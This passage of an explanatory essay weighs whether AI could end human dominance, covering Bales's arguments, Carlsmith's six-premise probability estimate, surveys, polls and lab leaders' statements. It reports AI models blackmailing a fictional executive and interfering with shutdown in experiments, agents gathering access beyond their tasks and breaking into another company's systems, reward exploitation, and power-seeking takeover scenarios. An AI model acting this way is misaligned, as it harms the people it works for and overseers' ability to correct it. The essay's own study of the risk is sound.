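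Rule by a few could still make a later loss of control to machines easier. Today, humans would lose their dominance only if millions of voters, officials, managers and judges stopped making real decisions. If twenty people held all the power, only those twenty would have to start approving whatever their AI systems proposed. Davidson would answer that twenty people could also agree to stop much more easily than millions could.

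## Would AI power come at people's expense, and how likely is it?

Most arguments that AI could end human dominance focus on showing that machines would gain power, and much less on whether people would lose any as a result. Bales thinks this last step deserves more attention. A country can grow rich without making its neighbours poor, and a powerful AI might likewise leave people as well off as before, or better off.

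### When one side's gain is the other's loss

The reasons for expecting machines to seek power are about the power to do things, which does not have to come at anyone's expense. Bales shows that this differs from illegitimate power over people, which one person gains only if another loses power, since there can be no master without a servant. The argument that humans must lose power if AI systems gain it confuses these two senses of the word.

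He offers two better arguments. An AI might seek power over people because it wants their labour or wants to stop them from switching it off. Or it might harm people without wanting to control them, while getting or using what it needs, like the mill that pollutes the village's river.

The argument about control applies only to machines in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". A weak system could not control people. An extremely strong one might have no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them, so it would gain little by controlling them. If AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through the zone. But the zone may not exist, because any system strong enough to control people might already be too strong to gain much from doing so.

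The same argument is most convincing if an AI would gain more by force than by trade. War is expensive even for the winner, which is one reason countries usually buy each other's goods instead of seizing them. People would fight back against an AI that used force, with help from their own AI systems. If several powerful systems were competing, people might ally with some of them against others. Trade can also give one side a great deal of control, as lenders sometimes have over borrowers, but it is much harder to explain how trade would subjugate everyone.

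A machine can take what people need even if they are neither useful nor threatening to it, so the argument about resources does not depend on a Goldilocks zone. How much it would take depends on its goals. A system that has one minute to advise on whether to buy a particular share needs very little, while one that has to make as much money as possible, for ever, could always use more. In the extreme version of this worry, which Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2008, such a machine would eventually have a use for the atoms in people's bodies.

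Bales concludes that people could lose power to AI in various ways, but that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI. The case for these is most plausible if the AI also has unlimited goals. He thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky's conclusion follows fairly well from their assumptions about AI, but he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative and is sceptical that AI will take over.

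His conclusion does not cover every route, because he sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals might together take what people need, as a swarm of locusts can strip a field though each locust eats little. Gradual disempowerment works similarly and would not require any one machine to be extremely powerful.

### Living beside a stronger species

Stronger animals often live peacefully beside weaker ones. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys without attacking the young, which would be easy prey. The wolves catch rodents much more often when they hunt among the monkeys, so they probably gain more by leaving the young alone than by eating them. People could do enormous damage to honeybees, but they breed them because bees pollinate crops and make honey. An AI might similarly look after people because they are useful to it, as Samuel Butler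 expected.

An advanced AI might also avoid people. Jellyfish and swimmers can hurt each other, but a swimmer usually finds it easier to go to another beach than to fight the jellyfish. Likewise, an AI short of electricity might find it easier to build a power station than to fight people for the grid. The most common relation between species is indifference. People have almost nothing to do with most deep-sea species, and an AI whose only goal was to play Go might have almost nothing to do with people.

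These examples suggest an argument for optimism. Greater ability would make it easier for a machine to destroy people, but also to trade with them or stay out of their way. Since most relations between species are not catastrophic, there seems to be no special reason to expect the relation between people and machines to be.

Most of the species people ignore live in places people have no use for. Animals that lived on land people wanted, or that were good to eat, did much worse. Much of the decline in wild mammals since 1850 happened through indifference, as when people clear forests to grow palm oil and destroy orangutan habitat without any hostility toward the animals. Farms cover nearly half of the world's habitable land, so an AI that sought good land would be competing with people for it. But computers don't need fertile soil, so an AI might be able to use desert instead.

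The peaceful examples are also more about survival and comfort than dominance. Honeybees may do well, but the beekeeper decides where the hives go. Avoidance and indifference could leave people in charge, but only of the places and things the AI did not take.

### What trade can promise

The economic principle of comparative advantage is a more precise reason for hope. Two parties can both gain by trading even if one of them is better at everything, because the gains depend on how much of one thing each has to give up to produce another.

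Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or 20 repairs in a day, while a person can produce one design or two repairs. The AI is a hundred times as productive at designing and ten times as productive at repairing. But to make one repair, the AI must give up five designs, while the person gives up only half a design. Both are better off if the person trades repairs for the AI's designs at any rate between those two, such as two designs per repair.

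| | AI's designs | AI's repairs | Person's designs | Person's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade: each spends half the day on each task | 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Trade: the person only does repairs, and sells one | 53 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

The AI now does only nine of its ten repairs itself, which leaves it time for 55 designs. It gives the person two of these in return. The AI ends the day with three more designs than before, and the person with one and a half more.

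So the person gains by trading, but she may not earn enough to live on. The AI would never pay more than five designs for a repair, because doing the work itself would mean making only five fewer designs, so she can earn at most ten designs a day. If the land that grows her food could instead power machines that produce 12 designs a day, the AI can outbid her for it, and she can't afford to eat even though she still has a comparative advantage in repairs.

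AI could come to compete with people for land. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. In a fairly cloudy country, solar panels on that area would supply roughly 10 kilowatts on average, enough to run about seven H100 chips and their cooling. Whether seven chips can do more valuable work than a person depends on the person and the job. But the chips and the models that run on them keep improving, while the amount of food a person needs stays the same.

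Something like this has already happened to working horses. Their number in England peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Steam engines were well over a century old by then, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled carts. Petrol engines could do those jobs, and by 1924 there were fewer than two million working horses. Clark notes that the horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but it was too low to pay for their feed. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules at the end of the First World War and only about 3 million by 1960. Feeding them had taken around a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, which farmers could then use for other things.

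People have advantages that horses lacked. They own the land and can refuse to sell it, and they can vote for laws that reserve enough of it for growing food. What happened to horses is therefore a reasonable guide to what could happen to people's wages, but a poor guide to what would happen to people who owned property and controlled governments. Kulveit and Davidson disagree about whether ownership and votes would keep protecting people. The United States has more than six million horses today, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them, so horses no longer have to work for their feed but do depend on people liking them.

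### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021, Carlsmith tried to estimate how likely the whole sequence is, from powerful AI to human loss. He split the argument into six premises about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, is strategically aware and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking | 65% | 65% |
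| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in such ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
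| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Human dominance would end at the fifth premise, since the sixth is about how bad that would be.

Anyone who thinks the first premise has already come true can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total to about 8%. That view is reasonable in late 2026 because AI agents can plan through long tasks and have solved famous problems that the best mathematicians could not, though it is less clear that they beat the best people at strategy or persuasion. If the second premise has also come true, as the market for agents suggests, the total is about 10%. But changing one figure is a reason to reconsider the others. If these systems arrived sooner than Carlsmith expected, researchers have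 had less time to learn how to make them safe, which would make the third premise more likely.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises alongside it.

### How far to trust the number

One objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many premises makes almost anything look unlikely, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate. Ten premises at 80% each give only 11%.

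People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Carlsmith's fifth premise is about a world where misaligned AI has already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, despite earlier warnings. Someone who pictures today's world instead will probably underestimate the premise's probability. If the third, fourth and fifth premises were each 15 percentage points more likely, the overall probability would rise from 5% to 12%.

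Carlsmith knew about this problem. He rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he deliberately kept his figures consistent. He also regards his total as a lower bound, since AI could seize power without all six premises being true. However, using fewer premises can lead people to overlook how much has to happen.

*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung 2024) uses only four premises: by 2100 it will be possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity; people will build it; some of it will be misaligned; and that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. At 80% each, the premises would have a combined probability of 41%. But the first premise already supposes a machine capable of disempowering humanity, which covers much of Carlsmith's fifth premise, so the shorter argument still includes the hardest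 step.

A more basic objection is that all of these inputs are guesses. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% partly with his mood. Geoffrey Hinton has called 10% a reasonable number to give governments for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) records that in April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%.

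Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In response, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that such figures have no data behind them and lend authority to wild claims. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can check how often it rained after such forecasts, but Hubinger has no such record. Shendruk is also inconsistent about the timeframe, quoting "within the next decade" but then describing the estimate as being about 2030.

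She is right that these numbers are not measurements, but the usual alternative is a phrase such as "significant risk", which could mean 1% to one reader and 50% to another. A government deciding whether to regulate AI also acts on some view of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. Carlsmith's figures are most useful for showing where people disagree. Two people with totals of 2% and 20% might agree about most of the premises and differ only over whether anyone would stop the machines in time.

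### What has changed since 2023

Hadshar reviewed the evidence for several of these premises in 2023 and called it "concerning but inconclusive". She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly chosen rewards, and weaker evidence that they learn the wrong goals even when the rewards are well chosen. The case for power-seeking rested mostly on theory. She thought nobody could be very confident that the risk was large, or that there was none. She had interviewed six researchers, all of whom worked on the risk, and no sceptics.

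The experimental evidence has become much stronger since Hadshar wrote. In experiments, models have blackmailed a fictional executive and interfered with shutdown. OpenAI's agents have gathered access that their tasks did not require and broken into another company's systems. Hadshar had suggested that earlier systems might not have been capable or goal-directed enough to seek power, and these results fit that explanation.

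Her doubts about scale have held up better. She found no case of an AI causing a catastrophe by exploiting a bad reward, and nobody has reported one since. The new evidence mostly supports Carlsmith's third premise and has much less bearing on the fifth.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

The best-known figures come from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. In one version of the question about extinction, respondents estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some gave very high figures.

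This question comes closest to asking about human dominance, because it includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. But it set no date, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. The results also depend on who answers. People who thought the danger was negligible had little reason to attend a public event at Harvard where organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the question, and the average answer before the event began was 50.5%.

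O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* They used an open question to ask what worried respondents most, so as not to suggest an answer. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team writes that the results suggest AI researchers are not concerned about an existential threat. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks than benefits.

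The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of human extinction may still worry most about disinformation, which is already here, and may expect AI to do more good than harm. The London team also collected its answers in the summer of 2024, before the release of models that reason at length and most of today's agents. Timing also matters in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%.

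The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent forecasts, made in May and June 2026 by a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The scenarios for AI in 2030 range from slow progress, where it is only a capable assistant, to rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

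| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Progress in mental work has since looked much more like the rapid scenario, though robots are still far behind it. In that scenario, the experts attributed about two-thirds of this century's total risk of such a catastrophe to AI. They also saw a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040, an outcome closer to the danger of rule by a few.

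These forecasts are only indirect evidence about human dominance, because they would include a pandemic that someone created with AI's help, even if the survivors remained in charge, but not a peaceful world in which machines made all the decisions.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 paper, posed the 2023 question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their answers add little independent evidence, because the models were trained on text in which people had already argued about such probabilities.

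### What the public thinks

Many Americans are more worried than the typical researcher in the 2023 survey. In a September Politico poll of 2,064 US adults, reported in the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. More favoured pausing development (48%) than continuing it (31%). A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

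*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Most people in these polls have no special knowledge of how AI will behave, so their answers are poor evidence of how likely a takeover is. The polls are better evidence of whether people would respond to a warning. Carlsmith's later premises require societies to fail to correct a danger they have already seen, which is somewhat less likely if voters are alarmed in advance. But public worry does not always change policy. The Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules and says the United States cannot pause because China would not.

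### Where people stood in late 2026

Some of the highest estimates come from people at the leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects higher figures, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, who gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people know the technology well, but they chose to speak publicly, so we can't infer their colleagues' views from their figures.

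By July, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns of a real risk that AI's abilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow development deliberately. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, described agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. He thought a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

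On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web. The same day, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. An agreement among all the leading companies could achieve far more, but it is still only a proposal.

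The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, thinks such measures fall far short. MIRI says that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It believes governments could still prevent this with sufficiently aggressive policy. Its reasons closely match Carlsmith's middle premises. MIRI expects superintelligent systems to pursue goals, expects those goals to be wrong, and thinks people could not survive the mistake.

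At the other extreme, Yann LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Milton Mueller thinks machines can't gain unlimited control because they depend on people and physical infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI a normal technology and expect people to stay in charge of it. Bales, a more cautious sceptic, regards the question as unsettled but thinks extreme predictions need stronger evidence than anyone has produced.

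MIRI and LeCun disagree more about whether anyone would build a badly designed superintelligence than about what it would do. LeCun expects developers to choose safe goals and include safeguards, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. MIRI thinks developers cannot choose a system's goals at all if they train it by rewarding its behaviour.
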